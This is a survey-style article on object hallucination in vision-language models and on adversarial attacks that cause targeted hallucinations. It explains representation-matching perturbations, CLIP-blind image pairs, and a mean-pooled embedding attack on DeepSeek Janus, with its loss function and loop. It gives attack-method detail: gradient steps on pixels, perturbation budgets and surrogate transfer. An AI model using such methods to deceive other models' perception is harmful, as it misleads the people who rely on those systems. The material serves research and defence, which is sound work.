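# Targeted visual hallucinations in vision-language models and the representation weaknesses behind them

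## How a vision-language model turns an image into words, and what counts as a hallucination

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, moderate uploads, interpret medical images and assist drivers. VLMs also report things that are not in the image, which researchers call hallucination. The form they study most is object hallucination, in which the model reports an object that is not in the image.

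Hallucinations can occur by accident on ordinary photographs. An attacker can also cause them deliberately by changing the pixels too slightly for most people to notice, and can choose which object the model will report. Researchers have not settled whether accidental and deliberate hallucinations come from the same weaknesses, or whether the same remedies work on both.

Newer models still have this problem. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), a small benchmark of pictures in which an object lacks an essential part, found that current models consistently describe the missing part as present.

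### From pixels to words

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that much hallucination research still uses, is a convenient example. It takes in a photograph at 336 by 336 pixels. Its vision encoder, CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, divides the photograph into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each of the 576 patches. Its layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of fur also contains some information about the dog around it. A small second network, the projector, then converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. The converted vectors are called visual tokens.

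The language model receives the visual tokens together with the tokens of the user's question. It computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the only entries were "Yes" with a score of 2 and "No" with a score of 1, their probabilities would be about 73% and 27%. The model outputs one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, write each step as p(y_t | v, q, y_<t), the probability of the next token given the image v, the question q and the tokens already written. The tokens already written therefore influence the rest of the answer.

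Other models vary this design. Qwen3-VL (Qwen, 2025) uses a different encoder, SigLIP-2, and a projector that merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token. It also adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, a technique known as DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that these extra streams have the same grid and token count as the main stream, so they add features from other encoder depths but no extra resolution. A few systems have no separate encoder. Fuyu-8B, for example, feeds the raw patches through a single linear layer (Bai, Wang and colleagues, *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2024).

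Two features of this design matter a great deal for attacks. First, each token's position is fixed. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, note that the patch grid in Qwen3-VL depends only on the resolution, so a token with a given number always comes from the same spot, whatever the picture shows. Second, the language model never receives the pixels, only the representation, which is the set of vectors that stands for the image inside the model. Two pictures with identical vectors would get identical answers, however different they look to a person.

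So researchers need ways to measure how close two vectors are. Cosine similarity measures how closely their directions match, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning a right angle. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between their entries, so it is 0 when the vectors are identical. Two vectors can match on the first measure but not on the second. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 because one is twice the other, but their mean squared error is (9 + 16) / 2 = 12.5.

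### What counts as a hallucination

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "hallucination" to any output that contradicts the input or established knowledge of the world, not just to invented objects. Mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids is an error of knowledge. Errors that contradict the image can concern objects (apples described as peaches), their attributes (a clock of the wrong colour) or the scene (a mouse on the wrong side of a book).

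Object hallucination here means reporting an object that is not in the image. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) calls this fabrication and separates it from omission, where the model fails to mention an object that is there. Most research concentrates on fabrication, partly because, as Bai and colleagues report, human judges mind a wrong detail more than a missing one. An attacker who wants a dog reported as a cat needs both fabrication and omission, because the answer must mention a cat and leave out the dog.

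Whether a model hallucinates also depends on how it is asked. *THRONE* (2024) calls hallucinations in free descriptions Type I and those in reply to a specific question, such as a wrong "yes", Type II. A model can make the first kind of error and avoid the second on the same picture. In the self-calibration study, LLaVA-1.5 described a clock on a wall that had none, then correctly answered "No" when asked whether there was a clock. Chen and colleagues repeated this check on captions for 500 photographs and deleted every invented object that the model, when asked, said was absent. The share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 49% to 36%. That is a real gain for such a simple procedure, but in nearly three quarters of the faulty captions at least one invented object survived a direct question, which a slip in the flow of a sentence does not explain.

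### CHAIR and POPE

The standard measure of hallucination in free descriptions is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. CHAIR_i is the number of invented objects divided by the number of all objects mentioned. CHAIR_s is the share of sentences (in later work, of whole captions) that contain at least one invented object. In one of their examples, the caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the photograph has no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is invented, so CHAIR_i is 0.33 and CHAIR_s is 1.

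A program does the counting by matching the words of a caption against the labels of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs annotated for 80 kinds of object. It sometimes makes mistakes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, had to filter out "orange" because the program kept mistaking the colour for the fruit. The wording of the request has an even larger effect. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that the original LLaVA's CHAIR_s was 32.7% when they asked for a short caption and 62.7% when they asked for a brief description.

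Li and colleagues' alternative, POPE, asks only yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a car in the image?" Half the questions concern objects that are present, and the other half concern absent objects chosen in one of three ways. The random split draws them by chance, the popular split takes objects that are common in the whole collection, and the adversarial split takes objects that tend to appear with what is in the picture, such as skis for a snowboarding scene. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that answers "yes" to everything earns an F1 of about 66.7, and MultiModal-GPT, one of the first models they tested, answered "yes" to almost every question.

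Some of POPE's labels are wrong, and reading off a model's answer can also introduce errors. A model's vocabulary holds several versions of "yes" and "no", with and without a capital or a leading space. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined a scoring rule that compares two versions LLaVA-1.5 never emits when answering. On the adversarial split, this rule gave an F1 of 76.08, while a rule that included the versions the model does emit gave 82.21 for the same answers. The gap of 6.13 points is larger than the improvement that five of the six papers they surveyed reported for their hallucination remedies. None of the six states its scoring rule, so nobody can tell whether the problem affected them, but small gains on POPE still deserve some suspicion.

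### Why models hallucinate without an attacker

The 2025 survey by Chen and colleagues lists noisy training data, strong language priors and poor alignment between image and text among the causes of hallucination. Bai and colleagues give a longer list. Most of the discussion, though, concerns weak visual features, language priors and objects that often occur together in the training data.

Visual features are weak when the encoder loses or garbles information before it reaches the language model. *VOPE* (2025) describes a visual error later in the pipeline, in which LLaVA-1.5 reported a bowl that was not there while attending too much to the wrong region of the image, where it mistook another object for a bowl.

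A language prior is an expectation that comes from text alone. In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, a caption put a fork next to a plate of broccoli. A model that predicted objects from the image alone did not list a fork, while one that predicted each word from the preceding words ranked "fork" first. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed LLaVA-1.5 a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. The model answered "seven" both with the picture and without it.

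Co-occurrence can lead a model to hallucinate objects that often appear with those in the image. A kitchen with a refrigerator usually has a microwave too, so a model tends to report one even when it is absent. Li and colleagues found that for photographs with a dining table, between 56% and 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables in COCO. If hallucinations were spread evenly across the 80 categories, those ten would account for about 12%. The effect does not fall neatly under vision or language, because frequent pairings create overly strong links between visual features and concepts, according to *Two Causes, Not One*.

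Researchers disagree about how much each part of the model contributes to hallucinations. Ren and colleagues attribute them mainly to the language model. They took the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had got wrong and tested its CLIP encoder alone on them, comparing the image's vector with the vector for "a photo of a" plus the object's name. The encoder was right 83% of the time, which suggests that it isn't the main cause of these errors.

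The other scores from the same test, 83.7% precision and 98.3% recall, count against that reading. If "present" is the positive answer, as it is in POPE, those figures imply that the object was in the picture in about four fifths of the cases. Most of the errors were therefore failures to report an object that was there. In the remaining fifth, where LLaVA-1.5 had reported an absent object, the same calculation implies that the encoder was right only about 15% of the time. The experiment is decent evidence that the language model overlooks objects the encoder has registered, but for invented objects it suggests, if anything, that the encoder gets them wrong too.

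A second result from Ren and colleagues is somewhat more convincing. They measured how much the model's output probabilities change when the image is removed. The divergence was 1.20 on questions the model got right and 0.46 on those it got wrong, so the image had less influence on the wrong answers. Here too, the wrong answers include both denials and inventions.

A more direct test runs the finished caption through the model again with a blank grey image. If the model still predicts the invented word, the word did not depend on the picture, and the detection study by Chen and colleagues classifies the error as language-based. If the prediction changes, the image contributed to the error. They note that errors in this second group can also depend on the preceding words.

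### Making it happen on purpose

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model err. Some attackers accept any wrong answer, but a targeted hallucination is an object hallucination whose content the attacker or experimenter chose in advance. A systematic hallucination is an object hallucination that recurs across a group of similar, unaltered images, as when a model reports a microwave in many kitchens that don't have one.

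Attackers usually compute a perturbation by gradient descent on the pixels. Training changes a model's weights to reduce an error score, called the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. With a gradient of 0.5 and a step size of 2, a pixel at 120 moves down to 119. Each step updates every pixel this way, and an attack often takes hundreds of steps. In a representation attack, the loss is the distance between the altered image's vectors and those of a target image, measured by cosine similarity or mean squared error. In an output-space attack, the loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce the text the attacker wants.

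The perturbation budget, ε, caps the change to any single pixel value. Ordinary images store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets a pixel at 120 move to any value from 116 to 124, a shift of at most 1.6% of the full range. Zhang and colleagues say attacks that align an image with a target usually have budgets of 8/255 or 16/255, which is 3.1% or 6.3% of the range.

Because ε doesn't measure how the whole picture looks, some studies also use the structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares two images window by window for brightness, contrast and pattern, and averages the results. Identical images score 1. Two plain grey windows at brightness 100 and 110 score 0.995 because a uniform shift leaves the pattern intact. Scrambled detail lowers the score much faster. A high SSIM is a reasonable sign, but not a guarantee, that an edit is hard to notice.

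What an attacker can do also depends on access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute exact gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. Black-box attackers commonly compute the perturbation on a surrogate, an accessible model with a similar encoder, and hope that it transfers to the target. (In papers on detecting hallucinations, white-box detectors use a model's internal signals and black-box detectors use only its outputs.) Studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet their own criterion for success, so a 40% rate in one paper may be harder to achieve than an 80% rate in another.

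Induced errors and natural ones can come from the same weakness in a model, so security and quality are not entirely separate problems. An attacker who changes only the image leaves the weights as they were, and the model was already capable of every response it gives to the altered picture. This is true of any adversarial input to any system, but it matters more when the weakness being exploited also produces errors on unaltered photographs. At least one attack is built on such a weakness. In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) alter images to provoke attention sinks, which are tokens that draw far more than their share of the model's attention. They target these tokens because they had found that invented content tends to follow them in ordinary captions too.

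## Why images that look different can share a representation

A vision encoder has to discard some information. It should give nearly the same vectors to two photographs of the same dog if one is only slightly brighter, because hardly any question about the dog depends on that difference. But an encoder can also give nearly the same vectors to pictures that no person would confuse, and the language model may then describe one picture as if it were the other.

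To find images that look different but share a representation, some researchers alter one image until its representation matches that of another. Others search unaltered photographs for pairs that an encoder confuses.

### Altering an image until it matches another

Early adversarial attacks on image classifiers aimed only to produce a wrong label. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) also targeted the classifier's internal vectors. Its representation attack altered a source image so that its vectors at one chosen layer moved towards those of a target image, while changing each pixel value by at most 10 on a 0–255 scale.

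The main network tested was Caffenet, a convolutional classifier. Near its output, a layer called FC7 summarises the image in 4,096 numbers. On 100 random pairs of photographs, Caffenet never gave the altered image its source's label, and it gave the target's label in 95% of cases. Five other networks gave the target's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

A matching label is weak evidence of a matching representation, because one label covers a large region of the space. The distance between representations is stronger evidence. On average, the alteration reduced the distance between the image's FC7 vector and the target's to 12% of its original value. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the target had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of the target's class. The altered vectors also looked ordinary by several statistical tests, unlike the vectors of images that Sabour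 and colleagues had optimised only for a wrong label.

Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually not as the target, so the match did not transfer well. With handwritten digits and low-resolution images, the perturbation budget sometimes had to be large enough that traces of the target became visible.

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) did the same with vision transformers, the kind of encoder most VLMs use, in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*. They mainly tested ImageBind, which places images, text and other media in a shared space. Its CLIP-type encoder turns a 224 by 224 image into a vector of 1,024 numbers. They used gradient descent to change the image's pixels until its vector matched the target's, which took about 3,000 to 25,000 steps, depending on the step size.

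ImageBind classified barely altered pictures of cats as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. It also gave slightly altered pictures of a church, some golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry nearly the same vector as a photograph of a boy with a tench, and put them all in that photograph's class. Even random noise could match a chosen photograph's representation. Examples from several other transformers, including BEiT and Swin, gave similar results.

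Salman and colleagues report the same result on every image they used, but they give no overall success rate and set no limit on how much a single pixel could change. The paper is good evidence that such matches exist in many encoders, but it doesn't measure how small a change is enough to produce one. Members of the group later used the approach to manipulate the paths of navigation systems, in *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (2024), and to make the VLM DeepSeek Janus hallucinate, in *DeepSeek on a Trip* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025).

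### Photographs that CLIP confuses by itself

The image of a church that matched the image of the boy with the tench had been altered. Neither study shows that two unaltered photographs of different things ever share a representation. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for such pairs.

"Eyes Wide Shut? Exploring the Visual Shortcomings of Multimodal LLMs" uses DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, to check whether two photographs differ. It searches two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", which have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. The two pictures often show the same kind of thing but differ in a detail that is obvious to people, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

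The MMVP benchmark contains 150 of these pairs and 300 simple questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing would score 25%. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, which implies at least 91% of the pairs. GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs and LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7%. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below chance. This can happen because a model that cannot tell the two images apart tends to give the same answer for both, and so fails the pair.

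VLMs tended to score lower on the kinds of question where CLIP scored lower, but this doesn't establish that the encoder causes their errors. Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and compared CLIP's scores on each pattern with those of the VLMs. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP-type encoders. But it was also 0.79 for Bard and 0.72 for Gemini, whose encoders are not public. The correlations are based on only nine patterns, and they could partly reflect that some kinds of question are hard for every model.

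Changing the encoder is a better test. When Tong and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 visual tokens from DINOv2 as well as CLIP, its MMVP score rose from 24.7% to 31.3%. The encoder therefore matters, though the model still got most pairs wrong. On POPE, the yes-or-no test for invented objects, the same change raised the score only from 85.9 to 86.7. Better features for the details that CLIP misses did little to reduce ordinary object hallucination, at least as POPE measures it.

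*Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) uses such pairs to look for hallucinations directly. It takes the 200 image pairs with the highest CLIP similarity among those with low DINOv2 similarity, and adds hand-written questions to make 800 initial test cases.

The encoder misses less than the name "CLIP-blind" suggests. CLIP compares images using one vector per image, while LLaVA-1.5 receives all 576 patch vectors. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) converted MMVP into a task of matching images to captions and tested CLIP against three VLMs that use the same encoder with frozen weights. CLIP matched 14% of the pairs, while the VLMs matched 31%, 36% and 50%.

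They also retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that its language model received only the whole-image vector. On a test of whether one object is to the left or right of another, its score on pairs fell from 68.9% to 8.7%, where guessing would give 25%. Much of the detail that seems to be missing from CLIP is therefore present in the patch vectors, so two photographs can share a whole-image vector and still give the language model different tokens.

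### What newer encoders have changed

Tong and colleagues also tested ten encoders directly, on 15 caption-matching pairs for each of the nine patterns. The table gives the share of pairs that some of these encoders matched correctly.

| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L, 224 pixels | 428 | 19.3% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L, 336 pixels | 428 | 20.0% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L | 428 | 23.7% |
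| EVA02 ViT-bigE | 5,045 | 33.3% |
| SigLIP, 224 pixels | 877 | 37.8% |
| DFN ViT-H, 224 pixels | 986 | 39.3% |

SigLIP and DFN scored roughly twice as high as the original CLIP. Some of that gain may come from the choice of questions. Tong and colleagues picked most of the image pairs because an OpenAI CLIP model confused them, and another encoder may confuse different pairs. This probably isn't the main reason, because MetaCLIP, which is the same size as the original but was trained on different data, gained only about four points.

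Larger encoders improved clearly on colour and on the state of objects but remained poor on the other seven patterns. Higher resolution barely helped. These encoders date from 2023 or earlier, and newer VLMs use successors such as SigLIP-2, the encoder in Qwen3-VL. The successors are still vulnerable to deliberate matching. Zhang and colleagues used it to steer both Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, which has a custom encoder.

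### Why tiny changes can move a representation so far

For small changes, a network behaves approximately like a linear function:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, f(x) is its representation, and δ is the list of changes to the pixels. The Jacobian, J, is a table with one row for each number in the representation and one column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that number changes with that pixel value. For ImageBind, the table has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns.

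Small changes to many pixel values can add up to a much larger change in the output of a single row of weights. A colour image of 384 by 384 pixels has 384 × 384 × 3 = 442,368 values. Suppose the row has one weight for each value, and every weight has a size of 0.001, some positive and some negative. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a budget of 4/255 allows each to change by up to about 0.0157. An attacker who knows the weights can raise the values with positive weights and lower the rest, so that every change increases the output. The output then rises by 442,368 × 0.001 × 0.0157, or about 6.9.

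If the signs of the changes are random instead, most contributions cancel. The typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values, which is about 665, and comes to 665 × 0.001 × 0.0157, or about 0.01. A computed change of the same strength on every pixel has about 665 times the effect. A network that is barely affected by camera noise can therefore still respond strongly to a computed change that is just as faint.

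Salman and colleagues measured a similar effect in ImageBind, whose representation changed about a hundred times as fast along directions from their gradient procedure as along random ones. For a single linear feature and 150,528 pixel values, the calculation above gives a ratio of about 388, so their result is in a plausible range.

The Jacobian also has a null space, the set of directions in which changing the pixels does not change the representation. Because the Jacobian has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, its null space contains at least 149,504 independent directions. In ImageBind, the representation changed about ten thousand times as fast along the attack's directions as along random directions in the null space.

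An encoder can therefore be too sensitive, so that an imperceptible change to an image moves its vector a long way, or not sensitive enough, so that an obvious change hardly moves it. Deliberate matching exploits the first weakness. CLIP-blind pairs resemble the second, but only loosely, because the Jacobian describes the encoder's behaviour only near one image, and two separate photographs are usually far apart.

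The two failings may also have different origins. Sabour and colleagues repeated their attack on a version of Caffenet with random weights. With one kind of random weights, the altered image again ended up at 12% of its original distance from the target, and with another kind at 26%. This excessive sensitivity evidently doesn't depend on what a network has learned. CLIP-blind pairs do seem to depend on it, since the CLIP and DINOv2 encoders that Tong and colleagues compared have the same basic architecture and differ mainly in their training. This is some evidence against a single cause for induced and natural errors, but the random-weight test used an old convolutional network, so its result may not apply to transformers.

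The linear formula explains why a single small step is so effective, but it does not predict where hundreds of steps will lead, because J changes as the image changes and a real attack recomputes the gradient each time. Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, computed the best change for that approximation, and applied it. The result never got closer to the target than 80% of the original distance at FC7, compared with 12% for the full attack.

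### How much freedom the attacker has

Counting unknowns and equations gives a rough way to compare attacks. Each pixel value is an unknown, and each number in the target representation adds an equation. A 384 by 384 image has 442,368 pixel values, so an attacker who only has to match one pooled vector of about 1,000 numbers still has about 441,000 directions in which to adjust the picture, for instance to make the change harder to see. The attack on Janus has this kind of freedom because it matches only the average of the patch vectors.

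If the attacker has to match 576 tokens of 1,024 numbers each, there are 589,824 equations, more than there are unknowns. In general, no small change satisfies all of them, so the attacker has to settle for an approximate match.

The count does not prove that matching a pooled vector is easy or that matching every token is nearly impossible. It leaves out the perturbation budget, so a solution may exist but require noticeable changes to the image. It also concerns exact matches, while an attacker needs only a match close enough to change the answer.

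In Caffenet, the number of equations an attack must satisfy is a poor predictor of its success. Matching the layer Conv2 means satisfying 186,624 equations, more than the 154,587 values in the input image, while matching Norm2 means satisfying only 43,264. With the same budget of 10/255, the attack of Sabour and colleagues reduced the distance to the target to 66% of the original on both layers.

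Zhang and colleagues found something comparable on video. Their attack matches every token, and its success varied by less than 8% when they sampled between 0.5 and 4 frames per second, even though the sampling rate greatly changes the number of tokens. They conclude that the token count alone cannot explain why video is so easy to attack. This is weaker evidence against the counting explanation than it seems, because each additional pair of frames also adds pixels to alter, so the unknowns grow along with the equations.

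Matching a pooled vector also gives the attacker less control. Two tokens with values 1 and 3 have the same average as two tokens with value 2. A language model that receives the tokens separately can still tell these cases apart, just as LLaVA-1.5 can distinguish some photographs to which CLIP assigns similar vectors.

### How a small change grows from layer to layer

An encoder is a stack of layers, and its Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so small effects can multiply. If each of 12 layers enlarged a change by 50%, the change would be about 130 times as large at the end.

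In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) followed this growth in ViT-B, a 12-layer classifier. They took 500 photographs, five from each of 100 ImageNet classes, and altered each one until its final representation matched that of a random target. Then they compared each original with its altered version at every layer.

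In the first three layers the two versions were almost indistinguishable, with 80% to 100% of the patch vectors having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their originals. The versions drifted apart gradually over the next six layers. In the last three, similarity to the original dropped sharply while similarity to the target rose. The drift was also uneven within layers. It appeared early in the feed-forward blocks, which process each patch separately, and was weaker in the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

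Islam and colleagues also ranked individual neurons by their influence on the output and measured what share of the top 2% for the altered image were not in the top 2% for the original. The share was small in the early layers, reached 30 to 40% in the middle layers, and later peaked at 60 to 70% before falling again at the very end.

Part of this pattern comes from how it was measured. The curve for the whole image tracks a summary vector, the CLS token, which starts out identical for every image, so any two images, however different, would look alike on that curve at first. The patch vectors are better evidence because they differ from the start.

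The attack also aimed to match the target's final representation, so the match had to appear there. When Sabour and colleagues aimed at a middle layer of Caffenet instead, the resemblance to the target usually began at that layer. The late jump in ViT-B may therefore reflect the attacker's objective as much as the network.

The early changes matter, though they look faint. When Islam and colleagues damped the suspect neurons in the first layer alone, ViT-B again classified most of the altered images correctly, while damping only the last few layers barely helped.

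## Matching the average embedding of another image: the attack on DeepSeek Janus

A classifier such as ViT-B only picks a label, but a VLM has to describe the image and answer questions about it, so a match inside the encoder might not affect the text it generates. In *DeepSeek on a Trip*, published in February 2025, Islam and colleagues tested this on Janus, an open VLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reported hallucination rates of up to 98.0%. Their attack matches only the average of all the patch vectors, which the language model in Janus never receives.

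### The model and the attack

Janus both interprets and generates images, with a separate encoder for each task, and the attack concerns only the encoder for interpretation. *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu et al., 2025) describes the current version, which comes with 1 billion (1B) or 7 billion (7B) parameters. The model scales every image to 384 by 384 pixels. A SigLIP encoder then divides the image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, and produces one vector per patch, or 576 in total. A small network called the adaptor, the counterpart of LLaVA-1.5's projector, converts these vectors for the language model, which reads them as a sequence.

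The averaging belongs to the attack alone. Write z_i(x) for the vector of patch i in image x, and N for the number of patches. The mean-pooled embedding is

ē(x) = (z_1(x) + z_2(x) + … + z_N(x)) / N

and the loss is the squared distance between the altered image's average and the target's:

L(x) = ‖ē(x) − ē(x_target)‖²

The attack adapts the embedding matching of Salman and colleagues. It computes the target's average embedding once and keeps it fixed. Starting from the unaltered source image, it repeatedly encodes the current image, averages the resulting vectors, computes the loss, and updates the pixels with a gradient step until a stopping rule is satisfied.

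This loop does not use the language model. The attacker does not choose a question or a target sentence, so the same altered image can be used with any question a user asks later. An output-space attack, by contrast, usually depends on a particular prompt.

Islam and colleagues set no perturbation budget. Only the step size and the stopping rule limit how far the pixels move, and they measure the change afterwards with SSIM. The step size evidently matters, but the paper reports it inconsistently. The method section gives a learning rate of 0.007, while the headline result, 98.0% with an SSIM above 0.88, comes from runs at 0.001.

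An SSIM of 0.88 can't be converted into a perturbation budget because the amount of change it allows depends on the image's texture. Suppose the alteration behaves like random noise that leaves the average brightness of a window unchanged. In a smooth window, with a brightness standard deviation of 5 steps on the 0–255 scale, the standard formula gives 0.88 when the noise has a standard deviation of about 4 steps. In a heavily textured window, with a brightness standard deviation of 40, it takes noise of about 21 steps to give the same SSIM. The figure is good evidence that the altered pictures still look like their sources, but weaker evidence that nobody would notice the alteration. It also makes the attack hard to compare with attacks that stay within 8/255 or 16/255.

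### Questions, image pairs and the judge

The test set, LSD-Hallucination, contains just over 600 pairs of source and target images. The images come from COCO, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, and SVIT, a dataset for training VLMs to follow instructions about images. The mixture is useful because results from COCO photographs alone might depend on the kind of picture VLMs see most often in training.

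Islam and colleagues asked Janus three kinds of question about each image. Suppose the source shows a dog on a lawn and the target shows a bus. A baseline question asks in general terms what is in the picture, a source question is about the dog, and a target question is about the bus. Each kind had an open form, answered with a description, and a closed form, answered with only "yes" or "no".

A second language model, Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, classified each answer as a hallucination or not. It processes only text, so it compared the answers with written information about the images.

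On open-ended questions about altered COCO images, the judge found hallucinations in 98.0% of answers to the general question and 97.5% of answers to the target question. On unaltered images, it found them in 10.0% of answers to the target question. Closed questions consistently produced higher hallucination rates than open ones.

The figure for the general question is more striking because nothing in that question hints at the target. A question about a bus can itself lead a model to describe a bus, but the 10.0% rate on unaltered images suggests that this happens far too rarely to explain the result. Sampling error is also small, at about two points for a rate of 97.5% if the three sources contributed roughly equal numbers of pairs.

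### What the 98% counts

For altered images, the judge counts an answer as a hallucination if it contains any element of the target, which strongly favors the attack. If the source shows a dog on a lawn and the target shows a bus, "a dog on a lawn with a bus in the background" counts in full, even though it correctly describes the source. "A dog on a lawn beside a road" might also count if the target photograph has a road in it.

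Overlap between the two images makes this worse. People appear in roughly half of COCO's photographs, so a source and a target will often both contain a person. Read literally, the rule would count an accurate answer as a hallucination. The original images do not fully control for this because the judge applied different criteria to them, so the jump from 10.0% to 97.5% combines a real change in the answers with a change in the criteria.

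Islam and colleagues also measured how similar the answers were to the text describing the target, and found only a modest rise. The rise should have been much larger if Janus had described the target image in nearly every case. Sentence-similarity scores tend to fall within a narrow range, so a modest rise can reflect a substantial change in meaning. Still, the two measurements are easiest to reconcile if many answers mixed content from the target and the source.

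That is enough to call the answers hallucinations, and a mixed answer can do harm. A moderation system that reports a weapon in a harmless photograph has failed even if it describes everything else correctly. But an attacker may want to hide the dog as well as add the bus, and the 98% does not measure how often the attack does both. Zhang and colleagues, who align each token with its counterpart in the target, count an attack as successful only if the model names the target, confirms that it is present and denies that the source is, so their success rates are not comparable with those in *DeepSeek on a Trip*.

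The paper's results section describes the 7B model as more vulnerable than the 1B model, but its conclusion describes the larger model as slightly more robust. The safest reading is that both are vulnerable and that the experiment does not show which is more so.

Images altered using the 7B model barely affected the 1B model, even though both sizes start from the same SigLIP encoder and the attack targets only the encoder. This is likely because the two encoders have different weights by the end of training. Chen and colleagues describe a last stage in which DeepSeek also updates the weights of the encoder used for interpretation, and each size goes through that stage with its own language model. If so, an attacker who knows only which public encoder a company started from may have little to work with once the company has trained it further.

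### Why matching an average can change the answer

Different sets of token embeddings can have the same average, so an attack that optimizes only the average could in principle match the target image's average exactly without changing the model's answer.

In a simplified example, an image has only two tokens, each made of two numbers. The first number measures how strongly the token indicates a dog, and the second measures how strongly it indicates a cat. The source image has a dog on the left and a bare wall on the right. The target image has a cat on the left and the same wall on the right. The last column gives the squared distance that each token has moved from the source, averaged over the two tokens.

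| Image | Left token | Right token | Average | Change per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Target | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 16 |
| Altered, dog token intact | (4, 0) | (−4, 4) | (0, 2) | 16 |
| Altered, cat spread evenly | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 12 |
| Altered, equal shift | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | (0, 2) | 8 |

The source image has a loss of (2 − 0)² + (0 − 2)² = 8, and all three altered images have a loss of 0. In the first, the language model still receives the original dog token, along with an unusual token from the wall, so it might well report a dog. In the second, it receives two weak cat tokens and no dog token.

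The attack favors the solution in the last row. The gradient of the loss with respect to token i is (2/N)(ē(x) − ē(x_target)), which does not depend on i, so the loss pushes every token in the same direction with the same force. If the tokens could move freely, they would all shift by the difference between the two averages. This shift matches the average with the least total movement. Reproducing the target exactly takes twice as much movement in this example.

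An equal shift adds evidence of a cat to every token, including the one where the dog was. It also preserves the differences between tokens, so the left token still contains more evidence of the dog than the right one does. A language model that receives these tokens has evidence of both animals, so its descriptions would likely mix the two. This prediction roughly matches the pattern suggested by the loose judge and the modest similarity scores.

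The attacker changes pixels and so controls the tokens only indirectly. Each pixel affects many tokens, and some tokens respond more than others, so the tokens may shift by different amounts even though the loss pushes them all equally.

The choice of which image summary to attack also matters. *VEAttack* (2025) argues that attacking CLIP's class token, which summarizes the whole image, disturbs the patch tokens less than attacking them directly, and that the gap widens as the number of patches grows. Changing the class token doesn't force a matching change in the patch tokens. Attacking the average of the patch tokens does change them, because the average can't change unless they do.

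### How much a language model can learn from an average

An equal shift changes the answer only if the average carries information about what is in the picture. The best evidence that it does comes from *Beyond Semantics*, in which Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens before passing them to the language model. The model's score on POPE fell from 87.3 to 87.1, and the largest drop on any of the four benchmarks was 2.74 points.

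Shuffling the tokens shows only that their order matters little, because the model still receives each one separately. To test averaging directly, Qi and colleagues averaged the 576 tokens into fewer and fewer groups, retraining the model each time, until the language model received a single token. Accuracy fell by at most 8.5% across three benchmarks, including POPE.

A single averaged vector evidently preserves a good deal about which objects are present but much less about where they are. The loss of location information is consistent with LLaVA-1.5's collapse on left-and-right questions when it received only a whole-image vector. The retraining limits the conclusion, however, because a model that has learned to rely on an average can extract more from it than Janus, which learned from separate tokens.

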